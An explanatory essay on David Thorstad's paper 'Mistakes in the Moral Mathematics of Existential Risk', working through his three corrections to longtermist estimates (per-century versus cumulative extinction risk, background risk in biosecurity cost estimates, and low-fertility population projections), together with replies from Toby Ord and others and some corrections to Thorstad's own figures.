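# David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"

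## The longtermist calculation and what the paper grants

"Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", by the philosopher David Thorstad, is about how much good we do by making human extinction less likely. Several well-known estimates are so high that almost any other use of charitable money looks wasteful by comparison. Thorstad argues that these estimates are too high, often by many orders of magnitude, because they mishandle risks that recur over long periods, leave out risks that an intervention does not reduce, and assume that future populations will be about as large as resources allow.

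The estimates come from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger thesis that these effects are the most important feature of our actions today. They take the far future to begin roughly a century from now. Much longtermist work concerns existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2013 as risks of premature extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are standard examples.

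### The price of a future life

The case for working on such risks is usually a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3.

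They then treat humanity's future in the same way. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. Over ten million centuries, that makes 10^17 lives if humanity survives, and 10^14, or 100 trillion, in expectation. Matheny estimated in 2007 that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction of one in two million saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

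The estimates Thorstad criticizes multiply the number of lives at stake by the reduction in extinction risk. The number of lives is so large that even if the reduction is tiny, the product is far larger than anything a conventional charity achieves.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) opens with an even cheaper example. Thorstad reports Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. He compares this with the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. (Greaves and MacAskill use about $4,000.) On these numbers, the asteroid search was about 35,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets.

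Asteroids are a favourable case for the longtermist, because astronomers can measure the danger. In *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, an article for Big Think, MacAskill (2022) writes that the Spaceguard survey found more than 98% of the asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. The survey cost a few hundred million dollars and lowered the estimated yearly risk of such an impact from about one in 200 million to less than one in 15 billion. A participant in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* points out that Thorstad grants in another paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*, that longtermism seems to have held for the decision to fund Spaceguard.

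The fourteen-cent figure matters to Thorstad mainly because it explains why he challenges the longtermist's numbers. Most critics of longtermism challenge its ethics or decision theory instead. Some deny that creating happy people is important, or give the well-being of future people less weight. Others object to gambling on tiny probabilities, or hold that duties such as reparation for past wrongs come first. Thorstad thinks that many of these critics face a hard task if they accept the longtermist's figures. Counting a future life at a hundredth of a present one, for example, only raises the price from fourteen cents to $14. The exception, he says, is a view that gives no weight at all to adding happy people, which can be defended whatever the numbers are. A smaller estimate of the benefit would make the other objections much more powerful.

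### Risk in one century and risk over many

Two distinctions run through the whole dispute. The first concerns time. Period risk, written r, is the chance of extinction within one period, here a century, given that humanity has survived up to it. Cumulative risk is the chance that extinction happens at some point during a long run of periods. If r is the same in each of N centuries, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times, so

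cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

Modest risks per century add up quickly. At 1% per century, the cumulative risk is about 63% after a hundred centuries, and at 20% per century it reaches 89% after ten centuries.

The other distinction is between relative and absolute reductions, either of which could be meant by "cutting a risk by 10%". A relative reduction removes a fraction of the existing risk, so a 10% relative cut takes 80% to 72%, and 20% to 18%. An absolute reduction subtracts a fixed amount, so a 10% absolute cut takes 80% to 70%, and 20% to 10%. The two differ greatly when the starting risk is low. Halving a one-in-a-million risk, as in the asteroid example, is a 50% relative reduction but an absolute reduction of one in two million.

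### The constant-risk model

Thorstad's companion paper *High risk, low reward* estimates the value of lowering existential risk in our own century using what it calls the Simple Model, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), names Thomas Adamczewski alongside Ord. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and that nothing of value follows extinction.

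Humanity then completes the present century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on without end. These probabilities sum to (1 − r)/r, which is the expected number of centuries that humanity completes, including the present one. This number is 4 if r = 20% and 99 if r = 1%.

Now suppose that we reduce this century's risk by an absolute amount f and leave the risk in every later century unchanged. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f. If we survive because of the reduction, we gain this century plus the expected (1 − r)/r centuries after it, for a total of 1/r. The expected gain is therefore f/r centuries.

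Thorstad's critique depends mostly on the r in the denominator. The more dangerous the coming centuries are, the less we gain by surviving this one, because something else will probably wipe us out soon afterwards. The table shows how r affects the value of cutting risk by 0.01 percentage points. Its last column applies the same formula to the $20 billion asteroid system, keeping the assumptions of ten billion people per century and a one-in-two-million cut in risk.

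| Extinction risk per century | Full centuries expected | Gain from a cut of 0.01 percentage points | Asteroid system, cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 18 days | $800,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 year | $40,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 years | $4,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 years | $400 |

On this model, the asteroid system costs less per life saved than bed nets, at $5,000, only if the total extinction risk is below about 0.125% per century. A risk of 0.01% gives the original figure of $400, because humanity would then last an expected ten thousand centuries, which at ten billion people per century makes 100 trillion people. Greaves and colleagues, however, get their 100 trillion from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-year future, not from a constant risk of one in ten thousand, and a model with a single fixed r cannot represent that chance.

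Thorstad takes the 20% figure from the people he is criticising. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. *High risk, low reward* calls this outlook "existential risk pessimism". It mainly argues that pessimism does not strengthen the case for reducing risk, and in most versions of the model weakens it. With absolute cuts, the same f is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%.

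The value of a relative cut does not depend on the level of risk, r. A relative cut f is an absolute cut of f × r, and its value is always fv, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. The value cannot exceed v, because even eliminating this century's extinction risk would add one more century in expectation. That would be an enormous good, though not an astronomical one, and any realistic project would secure only a small fraction of it.

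The mathematics here is not controversial. In his Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord writes that he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*: people cite low risk as a reason not to work on extinction, even though low risk in later centuries makes the work more valuable. The disagreement is over whether a constant r describes our situation.

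### What Thorstad leaves unchallenged

Thorstad starts by granting longtermists two premises. The first is a broadly total view of population, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. An additional happy life in the year 5000 therefore counts in full. The second is a broadly consequentialist approach to valuing acts that affect existential risk, which judges them by their results. Most people who resist longtermism would reject one or both premises. Thorstad adopts them because they are thought to be the most charitable to his opponents, and because they keep his argument separate from the ethical objections to longtermism. If the argument works, it should persuade even a convinced longtermist.

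He also models only extinction, leaving out catastrophes that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. He gives three reasons: many of the estimates he reconstructs have the same restriction, the value left after such a catastrophe may be small on many views, and including these catastrophes would make the model considerably more complex. The second reason makes it less odd to use Ord's one in six, which covers both kinds of catastrophe, in a model of extinction. But Greaves and colleagues argue that even people who are indifferent to extinction should care about lasting conditions such as control of human affairs by advanced AI with the wrong values, and Thorstad's formulas don't measure the value of preventing those. The formulas are still indirectly relevant, since a bad condition has to last a very long time to do astronomical harm, and recurring extinction risk would cut it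 short too. Thorstad invites readers to take his conclusions as conclusions about extinction risk and to think differently about other existential risks.

His remaining exclusion, and the most important, is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If it is true, a constant r is the wrong model, and surviving this century could be worth vastly more than f/r. Thorstad argued against the hypothesis in the companion paper, and he sets it aside here except for a brief discussion near the end.

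### From working paper to journal, and the word "mistakes"

Thorstad wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had also issued Greaves and MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism. He previewed the argument in a series of blog posts, and in July 2023 the institute released the working paper, whose title began with "Three Mistakes". *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* then appeared in the journal *Ethics*, online in September 2024 and in print that October (volume 135, issue 1, pages 122–150).

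Thorstad changed a substantive claim in the introduction after submitting the paper. The submitted version said that under many assumptions, once we correct the mistakes, the value of reducing existential risk will be "far from astronomical". In a later online comment, Thorstad recalls that a referee found this too weak because they thought the only assumptions worth considering were those that make the value extremely small. The new version says that under many assumptions, short-termist interventions, those aimed at present needs, will be more valuable than longtermist ones, even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed. This claim is bolder because a project can fall far short of astronomical value and still do more good per dollar than bed nets. Thorstad says he chose which assumptions to discuss based on what his readers wanted to talk about, and he mentions no new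 result behind the change.

Ord's first complaint was about the title. It alludes to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the mistakes Parfit describes there really are about morality. One of them is the "share of the total" view, which credits each person in a joint effort with an equal share of the result. If four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners and you are one of them, the view credits you with saving 25 lives, even if someone else would have taken your place and you could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Parfit says you should save the ten. Nobody in the example disagrees about the facts, so the error is in how the view assigns moral credit.

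Ord finds nothing like that in Thorstad's paper. Both sides accept the same moral mathematics, a large expected value calculation over the well-being of all future people. They disagree about how risk and population will change over time, and Ord considers Thorstad's assumptions about these more misleading than the ones Thorstad criticises. Ord adds that the framing sounds "a bit insulting" to colleagues who merely assumed something different.

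Ord is right about the allusion, and the paper partly supports his larger charge, since Thorstad says Bostrom's estimate, his first target, is misleading but not strictly false. Still, "mistake" is a reasonable word for leaving out a quantity that can change the answer a thousandfold, if the people who left it out had reason to think it mattered. One complaint in the paper is mathematical in the narrow sense. In a footnote, Thorstad objects that a well-known model of biological risk estimates the chance of catastrophe and the number of future lives separately and then combines them. The two depend on each other, because a riskier future contains fewer expected lives. Ord wrote that this objection intrigued him more than the "second mistake" it accompanied, and that he would have loved to see it developed.

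## Extinction risk over many centuries

In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom estimates the number of future lives under assumptions he considers conservative. He assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, that nobody creates minds that run on computers, and that a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

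The multiplication works only if the intervention adds 10^-8 to humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years. Thorstad points out that Bostrom must therefore mean an absolute cut in cumulative risk, and thinks this makes a very large change look small. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk per century, r, is constant, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, r has to be about 1.84 × 10^-6, just under two in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6 × 10^-6, which would make survival about eleven times as likely.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

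Thorstad also argues that cumulative risk is mostly beyond our control. We may be able to make our own century safer, and perhaps the next few, but we have little influence over the millionth century from now.

### Does the intervention have to make the future safe?

In his forum comments on Thorstad's paper, Toby Ord accepts the arithmetic and doubts that Bostrom would dispute it. He objects that the intervention only has to help humanity survive the present danger, provided there is some chance that risk later falls to a very low level for other reasons. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million chance would be enough for Bostrom's reasoning, and he guesses that the actual chance is much higher. He cites the nautilus, whose family has survived for 500 million years, as evidence that such low risks occur.

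Dan Keys, a commenter on Thorstad's blog post about cumulative risk, gives a numerical example of the same objection. Keys supposes that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of a billion years. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% would add 10^-8 to the chance of lasting the full billion years, even if the risk in every later period stayed the same.

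Thorstad replied to Keys that a constant r can be read as a rough average, which is reasonable if risk varies little between centuries but not if it varies a lot. He added that anyone who expects risk to decline should give a reason, because "assignments of probability are not arguments".

Ord and Keys seem right about what the intervention has to do. The constant-risk model itself points to a mistake in Thorstad's illustration. With r at 1.84 × 10^-6, humanity would last about 540,000 centuries in expectation, or about 5 × 10^14 lives at a billion lives per century. That is about five million times the benefit Bostrom claims, so gaining a hundred million lives cannot require the enormous change that Thorstad describes.

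A better version of Thorstad's point uses his result that an absolute cut of f in this century's risk is worth f/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. If risk stays at 20% per century, a cut of 10^-8 adds 5 × 10^-8 centuries, or 50 lives. To gain a hundred million lives, we would have to cut this century's risk by two percentage points.

Ord's one-in-a-million chance doesn't support Bostrom's figure either. If humanity has only that chance of reaching the billion-year future after surviving the present danger, reducing the danger by 10^-8 gains an expected 100 lives from that future. Gaining a hundred million would require a reduction of a whole percentage point. A reduction of 10^-8 yields Bostrom's figure only if a very long future is nearly certain once we are through the current period, or if we also count the much larger futures he deliberately left out. With a one-in-ten chance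 of the long future, the gain would still be ten million lives.

### What a century of biosecurity buys

Thorstad's second example also depends on the expected length of the future. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate the cost of lowering the risk that a pandemic or biological weapon wipes out humanity. Using a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, they calculate that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assume that it would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but extinction risk by only 1% in relative terms, since anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

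On their figures, extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 life-years (years lived by one person). That assumes ten billion people for roughly a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The cost per life-year saved is C/(N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the 1% reduction.

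N is by far the most uncertain of these, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate it in three ways:

- The survey at the 2008 Oxford conference gave median extinction risks by 2100 of 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones.
- Published estimates of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens imply a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then guess that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
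- Deaths in past terrorist attacks and wars follow a power law, a pattern in which the frequency of events falls off at a steady rate as their size grows. They extend the pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and assume that a tenth of these end in extinction.

They stress that all three are rough guesses.

Thorstad objects that the model leaves out background risk, the extinction risk that remains from other sources and in other centuries. Preventing a pandemic doesn't secure humanity another million years if a nuclear war is likely to wipe it out sooner. He splits the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a nonbiological part n, so that r = b + n, and assumes for simplicity that the two kinds of catastrophe never occur in the same century.

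Each century holds 10^12 life-years, and humanity completes (1 − r)/r centuries in expectation, which equals 1/r − 1. (Thorstad stops the sum at ten thousand centuries, but at the risk levels he considers the remainder is negligible.) Suppose first that the 1% cut in biological risk applies in every century. Total risk falls permanently from r to r − 0.01b, and the gain in life-years is

10^12 × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)).

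If the cut applies only in this century, it is an absolute cut of 0.01b, and the f/r result gives a gain of

10^12 × 0.01b/r.

This example uses the survey's figure for engineered pandemics, b = 0.02, and a total risk of r = 0.2, close to the survey's 19%. In the original model, the gain is 0.0002 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^12 life-years, or two more centuries of human existence, at $0.125 per life-year. If the model includes background risk and the cut is permanent, the gain shrinks to about six months of human existence, at $50 per life-year. If the cut lasts only for this century, the gain is about five weeks, at $250 per life-year. Thorstad compares these prices with a benchmark of about $100, which he derives from GiveWell's estimates for the best global health charities. He considers the benchmark generous to longtermists because it ignores any long-run benefits of better health.

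The table gives the cost per life-year for all three ways of estimating biological risk.

| Basis of estimate | Biological risk per century | Original | r = 20%, permanent cut | r = 20%, this century only | r = 1%, permanent cut | r = 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $0.25 to $5 | $25 to $500 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $156,000 |
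| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Some figures in the survey row differ from those in Thorstad's working paper. He gives the lower survey estimate as 0.5% instead of the original 0.05%, which makes his upper costs at 20% risk ten times too low. He also prints $13 where the table has $25, the figure the formula gives when total risk is 1% and biological risk therefore can't exceed 1%. Both errors favour biosecurity, so correcting them strengthens his case.

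### One century or all of them

At a total risk of 1%, the estimates in the permanent-cut column are almost identical to the original ones. Adding background risk seems to make no difference to them, and the cost rises a hundredfold only when Thorstad limits the cut to this century. He treats this as the first mistake compounding the second, because he interprets Millett and Snyder-Beattie as estimating the value of a 1% cut in every century.

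Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a cut in risk for only one century. They write that the $250 billion buys "1 century's worth of global protection", and their N counts the threats expected in one century. Thorstad's first step therefore changes their estimate in two ways, by adding a background risk and by extending the cut to every century. A background risk of 1% per century shortens the expected future from ten thousand centuries to about a hundred, which makes a life-year a hundred times as expensive. Extending the cut makes a life-year a hundred times cheaper, so at 1% the two changes cancel. His second step only removes the extension, which was not in the original estimate.

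The figures for a one-century cut in risk are still the right ones to compare with the original estimate, but they come from a single correction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity will last a million years if we avoid a biological catastrophe this century. Thorstad replaces the million years with 1/r centuries, which is a hundred centuries if r is 1% and five if it is 20%. This supports Ord's reaction to the paper that he couldn't see how the second mistake differed much from the first.

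The correction also leaves most of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own conclusion in place. They were mainly comparing extinction-level threats with smaller ones, and they estimated that guarding against a biological disaster with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Even with a 20% background risk and a risk reduction that lasts only one century, reducing extinction risk costs less per life-year than this under the survey and historical estimates. Under the pathogen-research estimate, the cost ranges overlap.

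Millett and Snyder-Beattie had tried something close to Thorstad's calculation. A constant extinction risk works like a discount rate, since each later century counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, and a risk of 20% per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. When they discounted at 1% a year, for policymakers who care mostly about the near term, the survey estimates gave a cost of $770 to $30,000 per life-year. The other two methods gave more than $100,000, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie conceded that healthcare would then be the better purchase. Thorstad shows that a longtermist who does not discount future lives, but expects high risk to continue, has to accept a milder version of the same result.

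### How long should we expect to last?

Ord grants that if average risk stays high, the value of avoiding near-term extinction drops from "overwhelming" to "large". But he doesn't accept that it will stay high. He considers it reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk will be permanently high. He adds that uncertainty about the eventual level of risk tends to lengthen the expected future. A 1-in-400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as the nautilus has, would alone contribute 1.25 million years, more than the million years Thorstad attributes to the biosecurity model.

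The arithmetic is right, and it shows that even a small chance of a long future is enough to produce the million-year figure. The nautilus is weaker evidence, because Ord picked it for having survived. It shows that a lineage can last 500 million years but is little guide to how often this happens. Humans also face risks from their own technology, which the nautilus never did, and the survey respondents rated engineered pandemics forty times as dangerous as natural ones.

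Another participant in the thread asked Ord why continued high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement, which seems correct. Ord thinks a more interesting criticism would accept the expected values and ask whether we should rely on them when so much of the total comes from unlikely, extremely long futures.

### When more danger means less value

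If biological risk is cut for only one century, the gain depends on b/r, the biological share of total risk. In the worked case that share is a tenth, so a 1% cut gains a thousandth of a century. The case for biosecurity is therefore stronger when the risk from pandemics is higher and weaker when other risks are higher. Even if pandemics were the only danger, a 1% cut would gain only one year of human existence, at a price of at least $25 per life-year.

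Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip". People who want more work on extinction usually argue that humanity is in great danger, and sceptics reply that the danger is small. If the risk level is constant, each side's claim may support the other's conclusion. He allows that extinction risk might be harder to reduce when the background level is low, which would be a competing effect. Ord, who had made the same point in *The Precipice*, was surprised that Thorstad cited the book in that discussion only as a source for the time of perils hypothesis.

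The timing of the other risks matters a good deal, because only those in later centuries shorten the future we gain by surviving this one. Under Thorstad's assumption that biological and nonbiological catastrophes never coincide, this century's other dangers don't affect the calculation. If we treat them as independent, an 18% chance of some other catastrophe this century lowers the value of biosecurity by 18%. This is minor compared with the two-thousandfold reduction in the worked case, which results from assuming a 20% risk every century. Someone can consistently believe that we are in great danger now and that reducing that danger is enormously valuable, provided they expect the danger to pass.

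### Keeping risk down

Ord's answer to the first correction relies on later generations to reduce risk and keep it low. Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations, and Ord thought that part of the paper "very good". If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and our generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to that target.

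Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that people would keep extinction risk very low over many centuries. Doing so may be impossible or may require large sacrifices. Each generation would bear only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. The rest would fall on later generations, and most people are impatient and only moderately altruistic. A generation also cannot monitor its successors or punish them for being reckless.

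Even a steady risk of one in a million per century would be too high for Bostrom's scenario, since it leaves a survival chance of about one in 22,000 over ten million centuries. For humanity to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, risk has to keep falling. To address this, Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a diminishing share of a finite budget of existential risk. For example, the budget might allow 1% this century and halve the allowance every century after that, so the total would never exceed 2%.

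It's far from clear how anyone could enforce such a budget over thousands of centuries. Thorstad also asks what we may rightly do to hold future generations to an agreement they had no direct say in.

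## The size of the future population

Thorstad's third correction concerns the size of the future population, which the calculations so far assumed would stay steady at one billion or ten billion. Longtermists usually take a region's carrying capacity, the largest population its resources could support, and multiply it by the time humanity might last. But the value of preventing extinction depends on how many people will live there, which may be far fewer. If the population keeps shrinking, humanity could avoid extinction for millions of years and still add few people to the total.

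The table gives three such estimates as Thorstad reconstructs them, followed by his figures for the same scenarios with a constant extinction risk.

| Scenario | Lives per century × centuries | Future lives | At 20% risk per century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 × 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 × 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
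| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 × 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Extinction risk shortens the future but doesn't change the number of people in each century, so the Milky Way figure is still enormous at 20% risk. The figure is this large partly because Thorstad spreads each population evenly over time, a simplification he makes in the longtermist's favour. At 20% risk, humanity lasts only four more centuries in expectation. In that time, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover 40 light years of a galaxy more than 100,000 light years across.

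### Thirty billion more births

For most of history, carrying capacity was a reasonable guide to population. When people could grow more food, they had more children, until food was scarce again. Industrialisation ended this pattern, which economists call Malthusian. The world could now support many more people than it has, but people have fewer children. Thorstad cites paid work for women, declining religious belief and new ideas about family size as reasons.

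A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each, or slightly more where death rates are high. Thorstad gives 2022 fertility rates of 1.1 in South Korea, 1.4 in Japan and 1.8 in the United States. The UN's current projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, which summarizes these projections, gives a world fertility rate of 2.3 and a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

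A newer estimate is lower. In "Terra Incognita", released in August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak in 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They put the peak at nine billion and world fertility at about 2.2 or lower (Red Star News 2026, *新研究*, "New research"). They also found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of stabilisation in any of them.

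The height of the population peak matters much less to longtermists than what happens afterwards. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would make the population fall faster and further than most people realise. Thorstad reports their projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more births will ever happen. At 1.8, the total is still only about 30 billion. MacAskill's estimate is about two million times as large. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, writes that 120 billion births have already happened and that, on this projection, fewer than 150 billion ever would, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have taken place.

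A rough calculation comes close to these totals. At about 130 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has about four billion people. If women have 1.66 children each and the replacement rate is 2.1, each generation is about 79% as large as the one before (1.66/2.1), and all the generations together come to 4 billion/(1 − 0.79), or 19 billion people. At 1.8 children each, the total is 28 billion. Thorstad says the result doesn't depend on the precise numbers, which is true as long as fertility stays well below replacement. But the total grows without limit as fertility approaches 2.1, so the projection depends on fertility staying below replacement permanently.

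If the population does shrink and only 25 billion future lives are at stake, Matheny's asteroid system would cost $1.6 million per life instead of $400. Ord's answer to the first two corrections, that extinction risk may eventually fall to a very low level, doesn't help here, because a safe but shrinking population still produces few people. But the third correction changes little on Earth for someone who expects a 20% risk in every century, because they could expect only 40 billion future lives anyway.

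### Will fertility stay low?

Some communities still have large families, and if their children do the same, these communities will make up a growing share of the population. In the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that low fertility is unstable for this reason. He expects selection to raise the birth rate eventually unless someone actively suppresses it. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling rapidly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. He adds that a small group would need many centuries to become a sizeable share of the population, and its customs could change in that time.

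The answer about the length of time seems the weakest of these. If a group starts as a thousandth of the population, has three children per woman and keeps all of them in the group, while everyone else has 1.66, it will make up half the population after about 350 years. The projection Thorstad reproduces covers two thousand. His point about inheritance is stronger. If more than 30% of each generation adopts the majority's habits, too few children stay in the group to replace its members. The objection holds only if at least one group keeps its losses below that level for centuries, and nobody knows whether any group will.

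The record so far supports Thorstad. Chappell quotes Spears and Geruso's finding that lifetime birth rates have fallen below 1.9 in twenty-six countries and have never returned above replacement in any of them. This is good evidence about the next few generations, but it covers a short period compared with the future longtermists have in mind.

Technology might also lead people to have more children, by automating housework and childcare or improving fertility treatment. Thorstad is doubtful because fertility continued to fall even as washing machines and disposable nappies saved parents a great deal of work, incomes rose, and working hours in many countries nearly halved. He concludes only that we should be less confident that technology will raise fertility.

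Ord makes a more general objection in his forum comments on Thorstad's paper. He grants that carrying capacity is probably a bad proxy for population in many situations, but thinks it is probably better than extrapolating today's trends for millions of years. He would add permanent population collapse to the scenarios longtermists consider, but expects this "won't change the EV much".

In an overview of the published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso writes that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace their own generation. Even if that is right, the expected number of future lives also depends on less likely futures. With a 90% chance of 25 billion future lives and a 10% chance of MacAskill's 5 × 10^16, the expected number is about 5 × 10^15, still a tenth of MacAskill's figure.

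Thorstad replies that someone can reject the pessimistic projections without expecting the population to approach carrying capacity, since it could settle well between the two. On Earth this makes little difference, because a population that recovers to one billion and stays there for a billion years still produces Bostrom's 10^16 lives. The reply is much stronger for the galaxy, whose estimated capacity is 10^15 times Earth's.

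### Settling the stars more slowly

Thorstad uses a model from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) to show that population growth matters even on optimistic assumptions. The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. Work on existential risk raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount p.

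Tarsney deliberately sets p very low. He supposes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, which makes p = 2 × 10^-14.

After the thousand years, people settle the stars in every direction at a speed s, which Tarsney puts at a tenth of the speed of light. Earth produces v_e = 6 billion QALYs a year and each settled star v_s = 300 million. Each year there is a constant risk r, here an annual figure, of an event that cancels the benefit of having survived, such as a later extinction. If n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years, the expected value of the work on existential risk is

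p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) e^(−rt) dt.

The settled region is a sphere of radius st, so at a density of d stars per cubic light year it contains (4π/3) × d × (st)^3 of them. The integral then comes to

p × (v_e/r + 8π × d × v_s × s^3/r^4).

This ignores the change in density outside the Milky Way, which makes almost no difference at the levels of risk discussed here. The last term arises because a civilisation that lasts about 1/r years spreads to a distance of about s/r, so it settles a number of stars proportional to (s/r)^3 and occupies them for a time proportional to 1/r. On Tarsney's numbers, the work on existential risk is the better use of the money if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century.

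Thorstad objects that settlers would stay on a planet until it became crowded and opportunities ran short, rather than moving on immediately. He allows a thousand years for this and takes the next star to be five light years away, which lowers the expansion speed s from 0.1 to 0.005 of the speed of light. Because the stars' contribution is proportional to s^3/r^4, reducing s by a factor of 20 lowers the break-even risk by a factor of 20^(3/4), or about 9.5. Thorstad gives the new break-even risk as 0.0000145 a year, while the formula gives 0.0000143.

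The working paper also says that at the old threshold of 0.000135, the public health programmes are now "five hundred times" as valuable. This looks like an error. Slower expansion divides the stars' contribution by 20^3, or 8,000, which reduces it from about 10,000 QALYs to 1.25, and Earth adds 0.9. The programmes are therefore about 4,700 times as valuable, which makes Thorstad's case stronger than he states.

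A footnote in the working paper appears to swap the two star densities as well. It gives 2.9 × 10^-9 stars per cubic light year for the Milky Way and 2.5 × 10^-5 for the space beyond, whereas Tarsney uses 2.2 × 10^-5 inside the galaxy and 2.9 × 10^-10 outside it. The swap is probably only a slip in the footnote, because the printed densities would lower the new break-even risk to about 0.0000015, a tenth of what Thorstad reports.

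The speed of expansion matters this much only because p is so small. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of 10^-7 for each million dollars. At that value, work on existential risk would be justified at any annual risk below 6%, even if nobody ever left Earth. Tarsney warns against taking such numbers too seriously, but this p is five million times his own, a much larger difference than the factor of 8,000 that Thorstad's revision removes.

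### Raising the population instead

If the third correction is right, longtermists may have higher priorities than preventing extinction. Thorstad suggests that when only 20 to 30 billion more people are expected to be born and many more are possible, enlarging the future population could be orders of magnitude more important than protecting it. Ten billion people per century for a million years would total 10^14 lives, four thousand times the 25 billion that current trends imply.

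The two aims also support each other. A larger future population makes extinction a greater loss, and Spears and Geruso argue that a very small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

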